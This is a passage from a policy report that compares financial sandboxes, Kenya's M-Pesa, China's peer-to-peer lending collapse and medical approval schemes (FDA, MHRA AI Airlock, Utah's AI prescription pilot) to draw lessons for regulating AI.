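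Regulators also learn from an unusual set of firms. Allen observes that companies have no reason to apply if their products already comply with the law or if they believe the law doesn't cover them. The admission rules skew the sample further. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* count it against an applicant if it has a large compliance team or a business model that easily fits the existing rules. In 2025, 87% of the firms that applied to the sandbox or its sister advice service were start-ups with fewer than 10 employees, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Watching firms this small test small products teaches officials more about the obstacles facing newcomers than about how a large company behaves when it has millions of customers and its own lawyers.

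Allen also worries that the regulator becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms it supervises. Officials choose a firm, spend months helping it and then share some of the credit or embarrassment for what happens. Much of what they know about the product comes from the firm itself, so they may come to see its risks as the firm does. They may also hesitate to warn other regulators about a product they have sponsored. The FCA does promote its participants to some extent. *Innovation Insights* presents firms that used the FCA's services as success stories, and mentions that one of them, Amplifi, later raised about £2.7 million. This shows that the FCA counts a participant's fundraising among its own achievements, though it isn't evidence that the FCA supervised Amplifi leniently.

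Critics who want less regulation have a similar concern. The Mercatus Center, where Thierer also worked, published Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox*. The paper supports sandboxes but warns that officials could use them to favour some companies over their rivals. It recommends admitting as many qualified firms as possible, setting the terms in advance and publishing detailed findings. Admitting that many firms conflicts with the close attention that makes a sandbox both useful and expensive. The FCA would have needed about ten times as many places to admit everyone who applied in the year to March 2026, though some of those applicants were surely unsuitable.

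### The trial across borders

A firm that sells in several countries may face a different regulator in each, so in 2019 the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of regulators, tried to run sandbox tests in several countries at once. Its pilot received 44 applications, and eight firms got as far as planning a test. JD Supra reported that none of the eight produced a plan that satisfied every country involved, and the pilot ended without a test.

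GFIN tried again in October 2020 with 23 regulators, a single application form and a lead regulator for each firm. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, according to GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022). The main obstacle was that each firm had to meet the separate criteria of every regulator it had chosen, and some had chosen more than a dozen. Several regulators accepted only firms that were already authorised locally or had an authorised partner, which ruled out some of the start-ups.

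In the two tests, Bedrock AI tried out a tool that searches company disclosures for signs of fraud or crisis, and BR-AG developed a template for sustainability reporting. Both products were meant to help regulators do their work rather than serve consumers, so they probably raised fewer difficulties than a new kind of loan would have. Allen noted in 2025 that no further round had followed.

This is a discouraging precedent for joint AI sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act allows. The EU does have an advantage, because its member states will be applying the same Act, whereas GFIN told applicants from the start that it would not harmonise anyone's rules.

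### The supporters' case

Supporters reply that regulators need some way to learn about new products, and that the alternatives to sandboxes are worse. Ahern (2021), in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, describes the sandbox as a stopgap while business models are still changing and nobody fully understands the risks. While the slower work of legislation goes on, a trial gives officials first-hand knowledge and makes the industry less likely to leave for another country. On this view, the Malaysian sandbox worked as intended, and the Canadian one went wrong because the general rules never arrived.

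The FCA claims more broadly that the sandbox brings products to market sooner and lets officials build protections into them before a full launch. *Innovation Insights* gives the example of Bourn AI, which tested generative AI for deciding on loans to small businesses. The FCA says the trial helped the firm move towards live operation and taught officials about using such methods responsibly in lending. Over ten years its innovation services together have supported almost 1,000 firms, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, although most of those firms never entered the sandbox.

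Authorised firms in the UK would have launched many of their sandbox products anyway, and a trial with a test plan and a case officer probably catches some faults that an ordinary launch would not. This benefit is most plausible where faults appear quickly and the firm can repay the customer. But no one has shown how often sandboxes catch such faults, because that would require comparing complaints and losses from sandbox products with those from similar products launched in the ordinary way.

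Newer research has done little to fill the gap. *The Role of Regulatory Sandboxes in FinTech Innovation* (2025), a comparison of the British, Singaporean and Hungarian schemes, still noted how little evidence there was of their effects on innovation and on firms. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) looks at which European governments adopt sandboxes and finds that only eleven of thirty operate one for fintech. The FCA's 2026 figures cover applications, acceptances and the reasons for refusal.

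The best-supported benefit of sandboxes is help with raising money, which is also the benefit that leading AI developers need least. Allen borrows an argument from fellow legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy that relaxing rules makes most sense in settled industries with little innovation, and she points out that investors were already putting large sums into AI. Her doubts about the usefulness of generative AI, which she based on the models of 2024, have held up poorly, but her point about investment has become stronger. A start-up building a medical or financial tool on someone else's model may still benefit from help with raising money.

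The FCA may already hold some of the missing evidence about customers. Every firm that completes a test must send it a final report on the results, and it continues to supervise firms that go on to full authorisation. But the FCA promises applicants that it will not share their information outside the organisation without their consent, unless the law compels it to. A regulator setting up an AI sandbox could make publication of the results, with trade secrets removed, a condition of entry.

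## What happened when financial products were allowed first and regulated later?

Regulators in Kenya and China each let a financial product spread to millions of people without the customer limits of a sandbox, and wrote the main rules afterwards. Kenya's M-Pesa, which moves money by mobile phone, became a lasting success. China's peer-to-peer lending websites, which connected savers with borrowers, all closed, and savers were still owed hundreds of billions of yuan.

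### M-Pesa's launch in Kenya

In 2006 only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account, and people who sent money home often gave it to a friend or a bus company. The mobile operator Safaricom offered a way to send money by phone instead. A customer gives cash to a local agent and receives credit on a phone account. The customer then sends the credit by text message to someone else, who can collect cash from another agent.

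Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya about M-Pesa, its mobile money service, in August 2006, according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written in close collaboration with the central bank. The bank's lawyers decided that M-Pesa was not banking, because Safaricom would not lend out customers' money or pay interest on it. This left the central bank with no clear authority over the service. Safaricom wanted more certainty before launching, so in February 2007 the acting governor gave it a "letter of no objection". The letter required Safaricom to guard against fraud and money laundering and to keep records that officials could inspect. M-Pesa launched the next month.

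The main protection was a pooled trust account at a commercial bank. It had to hold one shilling for every shilling of credit on customers' phones, and Safaricom could not use the money for its own business. Safaricom also sent the central bank monthly figures and asked for approval before adding services such as salary payments. In practice, this was close to a notification system in which the central bank could block new services, though its legal power to do so was doubtful.

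The checks had gaps. Consult Hyperion, the consultancy that tested the system's security, had also developed the software. The trust protected customers if Safaricom failed, but not necessarily if the bank holding the money failed.

M-Pesa had 175,000 customers by June 2007. Within two years of its launch it had more than five million, more than all of Kenya's banks combined. The banks complained that Safaricom, M-Pesa's operator, was doing their work without their regulatory burden. In December 2008 the finance minister ordered an audit, saying he didn't know "whether M-Pesa will end up well". The central bank defended the service in a newspaper advertisement. Parliament passed a payments law in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014. Kenya had 12.5 million active mobile money customers in March 2014, according to *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (di Castri, Gidvani and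 Muthiora, 2014).

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The best-known estimate comes from *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), by the economists Suri and Jack. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and reached 1,608 of them again in 2014. They compared households by how many more agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010, rather than comparing users with non-users, because people who take up a new service may be better off to begin with.

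Households that gained more mobile money agents nearby consumed more in 2014, and the effect was much larger in households headed by women. In those households, gaining six nearby agents rather than none was associated with about 18.5% more consumption per person. It also lowered the rate of extreme poverty (living on less than $1.25 a day) by 9.2 percentage points. Extrapolating to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimate that mobile money lifted at least 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. They attribute this to safer saving, more help from relatives in bad times, and women moving from farming into business.

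Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development* (2019), reject the estimate. They object that the study has no control group and that agents prefer to open where customers are richer. They also argue that it ignores failed businesses and existing traders who lost customers to new businesses.

The complaint about the control group is overstated, because households that gained few or no agents serve as a comparison group, though not a randomly assigned one. Suri and Jack compared households within the same small administrative area and found that the spread of agents up to 2010 was unrelated to earlier consumption. This largely answers the objection that agents simply set up in wealthier cities, but they could still have favoured the busier parts of a village.

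The objection about displaced traders is harder to answer. If a new stall near an M-Pesa agent took customers from a stall in an area with no agent, the comparison would count the second trader's loss as part of M-Pesa's benefit.

The results are also less uniform than the 194,000 figure suggests. When Suri and Jack measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, they found a gain only for households headed by women. By 2014, 35% of the original households outside Nairobi had dropped out of the survey, and the researchers had stopped surveying Nairobi. The blog post *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* sensibly advises handling causal claims from an observational study with care. M-Pesa probably helped many poor households, but the 194,000 figure is a rough extrapolation.

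Bateman and colleagues also blame M-Pesa for rising debt. M-Shwari, a later savings and loan service on the same network, had more than 15 million accounts by the time they wrote. Customers could borrow within moments, and sometimes did so to gamble. The trust account protected customers' balances but was not meant to prevent excessive borrowing. Checking the first version of a product may reveal little about what companies later build on it.

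### Peer-to-peer lending in China

On an ordinary peer-to-peer platform, savers lend to strangers, and the platform earns a fee for introducing them and assessing the borrower. If the borrower defaults, the saver takes the loss. China's first platform of this kind opened in about 2007. Banks paid savers around 3% a year, while most platforms offered 12% to 24%. Many small firms that could not get a bank loan welcomed the new source of money.

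The authorities saw the danger early. On 13 September 2011 the banking regulator warned that this lending was likely to turn into illegal fundraising without intensive supervision (Xinhua, *Banking watchdog warns of P2P loan risk*, 2011). The central bank issued its own warning in 2013. ChinaFile's *Central Bank Raises the Red Flag over P2P Lending Risks* quotes an executive at one platform who admitted that companies could still misappropriate clients' money even when a separate payment company held it.

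The government issued its first guidance in July 2015 and the main rules in August 2016, nearly five years after the 2011 warning. *PS14 Lessons from the rise and fall of Chinese peer-to-peer lending* (Chen, Kavuri and Milne, 2021) gives two reasons for the delay. Officials wanted small firms to get credit, and they believed they could simply close the industry if it went wrong. The table uses the paper's figures to show what happened to the industry while they waited.

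| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,575 | 2,595 | 2,448 |
| Lending during the year, in billions of dollars | 0.5 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 37.9 | 147.3 | 309.6 |
| Investors, in millions | – | – | 0.25 | 1.16 | 5.86 | 13.75 |
| Platforms failed or in trouble so far | – | – | – | 395 | 1,686 | 3,407 |

Most Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms went from matching savers with borrowers to promising to repay savers even if the borrower defaulted. This effectively made them banks, but without a bank's capital. Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China*, considers these guarantees the main cause of the collapse. In his model, competition made the problem worse because each platform had more reason to offer a guarantee as the number of rivals grew.

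Some platforms were simply frauds. Ezubao, which failed in December 2015, had about 900,000 investors, and 95% of the projects it advertised were fake.

The 2016 rules banned guarantees, capped loan sizes and required platforms to keep clients' money at a bank. Many platforms ignored them. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, explained why in Caixin's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn’t Be Possible* (2018). The national regulator had only two or three full-time staff working out how to regulate thousands of platforms, and it left supervision to local governments, some of which relied on the platforms for money. One lender Chorzempa visited told him it financed government projects that banks refused to fund.

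China's peer-to-peer lending platforms had 621 billion yuan in outstanding loans in mid-2016, according to China Daily's *'Milestone' regulation formulated to standardize P2P lending companies* (2016). Two years later, under the new rules, they had more than 1.3 trillion. Then savers panicked. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a report that 243 platforms went bust between June and August 2018. Savers protested in the streets, and the authorities eventually decided to wind the industry down. No platforms were left by mid-November 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

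Chorzempa puts the peak at 3,500 platforms in November 2015, while one official at the regulator put it at about 5,000 and the regulator's chairman at about 6,000. The higher figures may include platforms that had already closed. Of the 6,292 closed platforms that Huang counts, 19% had owners who ran off, and regulators were investigating another 6% for possible fraud. Many of the others ran short of cash or investors, or their owners shut them down.

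The losses were still large. In August 2020 the regulator's chairman said that investors were owed more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion), according to Bloomberg's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*. Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reported that by February 2021 police had recovered just over 80 billion yuan in assets, about a tenth of that sum. An investor told the South China Morning Post that much of the missing money was life savings and old people's pensions.

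### Why the two cases ended differently

Neither slow lawmaking nor fast growth explains the difference. Kenya took more than four years after M-Pesa's launch to pass a payments law, almost as long as China took between the first warning and the main rules. M-Pesa's customer numbers doubled about every three months between June 2007 and September 2008, starting from a small base, while Chinese peer-to-peer lending doubled about every six and a half months between 2011 and 2016.

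Before regulation arrived, M-Pesa's customers were much better protected than savers on the Chinese platforms. If the central bank had closed M-Pesa in 2008, the trust account should have held enough to repay everyone. A Chinese platform had usually passed its savers' money on to borrowers or, in a fraud, to earlier savers or the owner, so regulators who closed it might be unable to return the money.

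China could have required lending platforms to keep clients' money at a bank in 2011, as it did in 2016. This would have made theft harder, but it would not have made bad borrowers repay. M-Pesa was easier to make safe because a transfer is over in seconds, while a loan lasts for months and can fail even if everyone is honest. Some of Kenya's success is therefore due to the product rather than to its central bank.

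Kenya also had far less to supervise. A few officials can read one company's monthly figures and call its managers in for questions, but they cannot do that with 2,000 companies. A local official told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the Chinese regulator knew little about what the platforms were doing. Good data would have been of limited use to two or three officials. The 2016 rules covered most of the dangerous practices, but loans still doubled afterwards because hardly anyone enforced the rules.

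A single dominant firm was easier to supervise but bad for competition. Safaricom's rival Zain complained that the central bank had favoured Safaricom, and in December 2008 Zain was still waiting for clearance to launch its new service. Bateman and colleagues object that M-Pesa's profits go mostly to foreign shareholders, although by their own figures the Kenyan government owns 35% of Safaricom.

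Frontier AI resembles the Kenyan case as long as only a handful of developers run the models, on their own computers. Open-weight models are closer to the Chinese case because thousands of firms can run them.

### Evidence beyond the two cases

Kenya and China cannot show whether it is better on average to allow a product first and regulate it later, because both cases are well known for how they ended. By the end of 2015 there were 271 mobile money services in 93 countries, according to Suri and Jack, and most never became as famous as M-Pesa. Zain launched a competitor in Kenya in 2007, and it failed.

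Huang's figures for peer-to-peer lending cover eight countries. In 2018, China's platforms lent $208 billion, compared with $27 billion in the United States and $6 billion in Britain. A few platforms dominated the American and British markets. They left the risk of default with savers, and most survived. Britain made platforms pass a basic fitness test even before 2014, when the FCA began to require full authorisation.

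This suggests that such an industry can survive early supervision. It is weak evidence that supervision saved the British and American platforms, because Huang also points to their more experienced investors and better credit records for borrowers. A fairer test would follow every mobile money service or lending platform launched in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and compare those checked before launch with those that were not.

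### How long did the regulators have?

The faster a financial product grows, the less time regulators have to intervene, because closing it hurts more people every month. The time left is the product's doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings before closure becomes too painful. If a market is three doublings from that point and grows at the pace of Chinese peer-to-peer lending, the regulator has about 19 months to write rules, hire staff and begin enforcement. If the market doubles every month, the regulator has three months.

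China could probably have acted with the least harm in 2012 or 2013. Officials who thought they could simply close the industry may well have been right in 2012, when 200 platforms lent $3.2 billion that year. By 2015, when Ezubao made the danger obvious, yearly lending was almost 300 times its 2011 level. Strict enforcement would then have bankrupted many platforms and exposed their losses, but leaving them open let the losses grow. Many savers also believed that the government would rescue them, and local officials would have lost a source of credit. A regulator that waits for visible harm in a market like this will probably act too late to return people's money.

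Kenya had years to write its general rules because the central bank had settled before launch where customers' money would be kept and what Safaricom had to report. It had much less time to reconsider the service itself. When the finance minister ordered his audit, 21 months after launch, closing M-Pesa would have cut off millions of people from their usual way of sending money. A company can also use its customers' dependence to argue against later rules, whether good or bad. When the government moved in 2018 to put a 2% tax on mobile transfers to help pay for health care, Safaricom fought it on the grounds that it would hurt the poor.

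AI models can reach the public much faster than either product did. M-Pesa took almost two years to gain five million customers. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 reached far more people in the three days before its recall. Most of them could go back to an older model, so they depended on it less than Kenyans did on M-Pesa, but the recall still met resistance.

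## What do medical approval and medical sandboxes show?

Medical regulators mostly check a product before patients get it, whereas Kenya and China let financial products reach customers first. Regulators have done this long enough for researchers to study mistaken approvals, mistaken refusals and the harm caused by delay. They have also tried lighter schemes alongside the strict ones, and several of the newest involve AI.

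### How drugs and devices reach patients

In the United States, a company deals with the FDA twice before it can sell a new drug. After laboratory and animal tests, it notifies the agency of its plan to test the drug on people and can start after 30 days unless the agency blocks the plan. To sell the drug, the company needs explicit approval, and it normally has to complete three phases of trials first.

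Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is used to find a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The FDA's guide to drug development suggests that about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and a quarter or slightly more of the rest get through phase 3, so roughly one in 15 gets through all three. Most failures therefore happen before phase 3, while few people are taking the drug.

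Most medical devices take an easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains that the maker must show its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and generally doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Only the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that they are safe and effective. The law calls a 510(k) application a notification, but the maker must wait for clearance before selling the device, so both routes require permission.

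A long chain of comparisons can pass an old fault on to new devices. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on an older device that was under recall at the time. These devices were also more likely to be recalled themselves.

### Does approval delay useful drugs?

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected on safety grounds. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective, and to wait for explicit approval before selling it.

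The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this change in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used the earlier growth of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number had fallen from roughly 40 a year to roughly 16, and he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions. In the same year William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many new drugs had reached Britain before the United States, which became known as the "drug lag".

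Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that it fell in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was less strict. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the law probably explains a good part of the American decline, but much less than Peltzman thought.

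Peltzman also judged a drug's value by how well it sold, assuming that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work. This is hard to believe, because by 1984 the FDA had reviewed about 3,400 products that entered the market before 1962 and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Losing new drugs matters less if a third of them would have been useless. Early access can also do damage. From 1970, British doctors could prescribe practolol, a heart drug that the United States never approved. It harmed some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

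Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers and make decisions faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster decisions saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. But the fees came with deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers can apparently make an agency faster while keeping it safe enough, but rushing the reviewers it already has is riskier.

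Good evidence shows that approval caused some harmful delay, though Peltzman's estimate is probably too high. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm approval prevented over the same decades, because that would require knowing what companies would have sold without it.

### How often do cleared devices fail?

Recalls are the easiest mistakes to count for medical devices. A device recall can be a withdrawal or a correction, such as a software update. Of 45,182 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, 11.4% had at least one recall, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, which counted plastic surgery devices separately.

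Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 devices and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of devices cleared through the less strict 510(k) route, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind of recall. But the FDA sends the riskiest devices, such as heart implants, through the stricter route, so we can't judge from recall rates which route works better.

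Comparisons among AI devices are somewhat fairer, because nearly all of them took the 510(k) route. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 of these devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, many of them more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported testing on patients or patient data had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

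Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in a largely overlapping set of 903 devices.

| AI devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a reported clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information either way | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
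| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The lower rows suggest that differences in hardware could help explain the upper ones. A scanner with AI built in can overheat or lose its connection whether or not its software was clinically tested. The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features. For a typical radiology device that combined hardware and software and had no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The margins of error are so wide that there may be no difference. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high.

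Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The paper suggests that investors push such companies to launch too fast. Alternatively, these companies may sell to more hospitals, which would then find more faults.

A device can also avoid recall without helping patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on registry links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials. Even if it missed nine out of ten, most of the devices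 would have reached hospitals without a trial. The manufacturer of an AI device that passed a permission-first regime may therefore have shown only that the device resembles an older one.

### Accelerated approval

For ordinary drug approval, the FDA usually requires evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval, based on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. For cancer drugs, this measure is often whether tumours shrink. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

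Accelerated approval brought non-cancer drugs to patients about 4.5 years sooner, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, which covers 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. Three quarters of these uses later received full approval. One in five confirmatory trials fell short of the FDA's requirements, yet the agency withdrew approval for only one of the 57 uses for lack of benefit, more than 11 years after granting it. It withdrew none for safety reasons, though it often added its most serious warning to the label after approval.

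Withdrawal is more common for cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 uses approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had full approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were unresolved. Almost a quarter of the resolved cases ended in withdrawal, after a median of 3.8 years.

Withdrawals used to take much longer. Across all types of drug, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 10.4 years for approvals granted between 1992 and 2001 and 9.7 years for those granted in the next decade, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Recent times look shorter partly because a drug approved in 2018 hasn't been on the market long enough to be withdrawn after ten years.

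The condition attached to the approval is also weaker than it sounds, because the approval doesn't lapse when the trial is late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that by August 2025, 18 of the 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their trial deadline. A company can also fight a withdrawal. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. Its makers contested the FDA's decision to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and made withdrawal quicker.

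AI developers replace their models every few months, so a withdrawal that took 3.8 years would come several generations too late. In an AI version of accelerated approval, permission would need to expire on a set date unless the developer had delivered the evidence. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that clearances for AI devices should lapse without confirmatory data.

### The FDA's attempt to approve firms

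Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI developers as firms has a medical precedent. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot to see whether it could vet a software company thoroughly once and then require less information about each of its products. Medical software changes too often for the review process that Congress designed in 1976. A company with good engineers and honest complaint records should be able to make a safe update without months of review.

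The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot had nine participants because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more people or organisations. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), officials appraised each firm's culture and working methods, and planned to combine this with a shorter review of each product and continuous monitoring after launch. They tried the method on old applications and alongside some new ones, but every product still went through the ordinary process.

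The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons. It could not require participants to provide information beyond what was already required by law, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. It had also limited the pilot to one approval route, for new types of device with no predecessor, and few products used that route. Any special rules it made for that route would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA concluded that the approach was impractical without a new law.

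Some of the trouble came from the method. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria because officials didn't want to narrow the design too early, so the results were too vague to base decisions on. The team collected 250 possible measures of a good company, from complaints to how often it had to undo an update. Reviewers who had not taken part in an appraisal found short summaries of it worse than useless because they raised more questions than they answered.

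The FDA's most important finding for AI was that, for moderate-risk devices in general, appraising the company could not replace checking each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. The appraisal could still shorten the rest of the review. This is only mild evidence against relying on a firm's licence alone, because the pilot never got far enough to compare approved firms' products with others.

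### The AI Airlock

In spring 2024 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened a sandbox for AI medical devices called the AI Airlock. In its first real-world tests, the AI ran in hospitals alongside normal care and nobody used its output to treat a patient, whereas firms in the FCA's sandbox started with real customers. Developers could see how well their product worked with real records and tired staff without its mistakes hurting anyone.

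The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot received 40 applications and accepted five, of which four finished, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One company, AutoMedica, asked two versions of its system 436 medical questions. The ordinary version made up information 23 times, while the version that looked up its answers in official clinical guidelines never did. Another company, Newton's Tree, monitored AI at two hospital sites and found that staff at one were relying on it too much, partly because of fatigue and time pressure.

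The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. They included tools for summarising patients' records, spotting skin cancer, identifying genetic eye disease and reading tissue slides. The most instructive was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes two of TORTUS's safeguards. A filter for invented content worked both in the laboratory and in real use. A safeguard against users manipulating the system did well in the laboratory but made no significant difference in practice, because the doctors using it weren't trying to manipulate it.

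TORTUS also tended to exceed its stated purpose. About 39% of real-world notes contained material outside that purpose without active safeguards, and about 20% still did with them. A note-taker that starts suggesting diagnoses has become a different and riskier kind of device, even if nobody intended the change. Laboratory tests of frontier models could likewise miss what ordinary users do if they concentrate on determined attackers.

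The trials also raised doubts about a popular safeguard, having a person check the output. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision, so roughly one item in 90 was wrong. Experts at the MHRA's workshops expected doctors to read such reliable notes less carefully over time, making the remaining errors harder to catch. Doctors at the same workshops admitted that they couldn't promise 99% accuracy in their own notes either.

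So far the Airlock has changed the regulator's plans more than its rules. An outside evaluation found that participants were happy with the process but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. The MHRA has recommended such guidance, addressing most of the recommendations to itself, and has funding for three more years. In September 2026 a commission that the MHRA had set up went further, proposing that hospitals use a new AI model under close supervision until it qualified for fuller authorisation. The government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the idea to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The government said it would respond later.

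### Approved change plans

A pill stays the same after approval, but makers of AI devices will want to improve them. Requiring a new approval for every update may leave patients living with a known fault for months. But if updates never need approval, the product in use may soon have little in common with the one the regulator checked.

Regulators have begun to address this with predetermined change control plans. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and submits the plan with the product. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without asking again. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* describes similar draft rules in Britain, under which an outside certifier would approve the plan. Those rules would not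 cover the lowest-risk devices, which no outside body certifies.

The Airlock produced a worked example of a plan for changing Safe Summarisation, a tool in England's health service that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. The plan covers changes to the tool's instructions, reference data, monitoring and even the general AI model underneath. Each change has a defined trigger, required evidence and a human sign-off. The team continuously tracks measures such as the rate of invented content, and a new version that misses the threshold can't go live.

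Deciding which changes belong in a plan is harder. MHRA found that the technical type of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Replacing the underlying model could be a minor change if the new one came from the same family. A skin cancer tool could become much riskier without any change to its software if the clinic stopped asking a doctor to confirm its results. Thresholds are also difficult to set, especially for rare diseases, where a product may be used on too few patients for anyone to notice a decline in its performance.

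Of the medical schemes described here, change plans are probably the easiest to apply to frontier AI, since developers also update their models constantly. The regulator would still need to be confident in the first version, and a plan can only cover changes whose effects the developer can measure.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah has gone further than Britain by letting AI affect real patients' treatment. In January 2026, under the state sandbox law, it began a trial in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system can add 30, 60 or 90 days to a prescription that a licensed professional has already written, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The trial covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients, according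 to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

State and federal law don't normally let software handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

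An agreement rate of 91% means that doctors would have stopped or changed about one in 11 of the renewals that the AI recommended. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, and two doctors would not always agree either. To judge the system fairly, the state would need to know how often doctors disagree with each other and what happened to the patients. Like the FCA's tests, the trial is too small to reveal rare harms. Even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 80.

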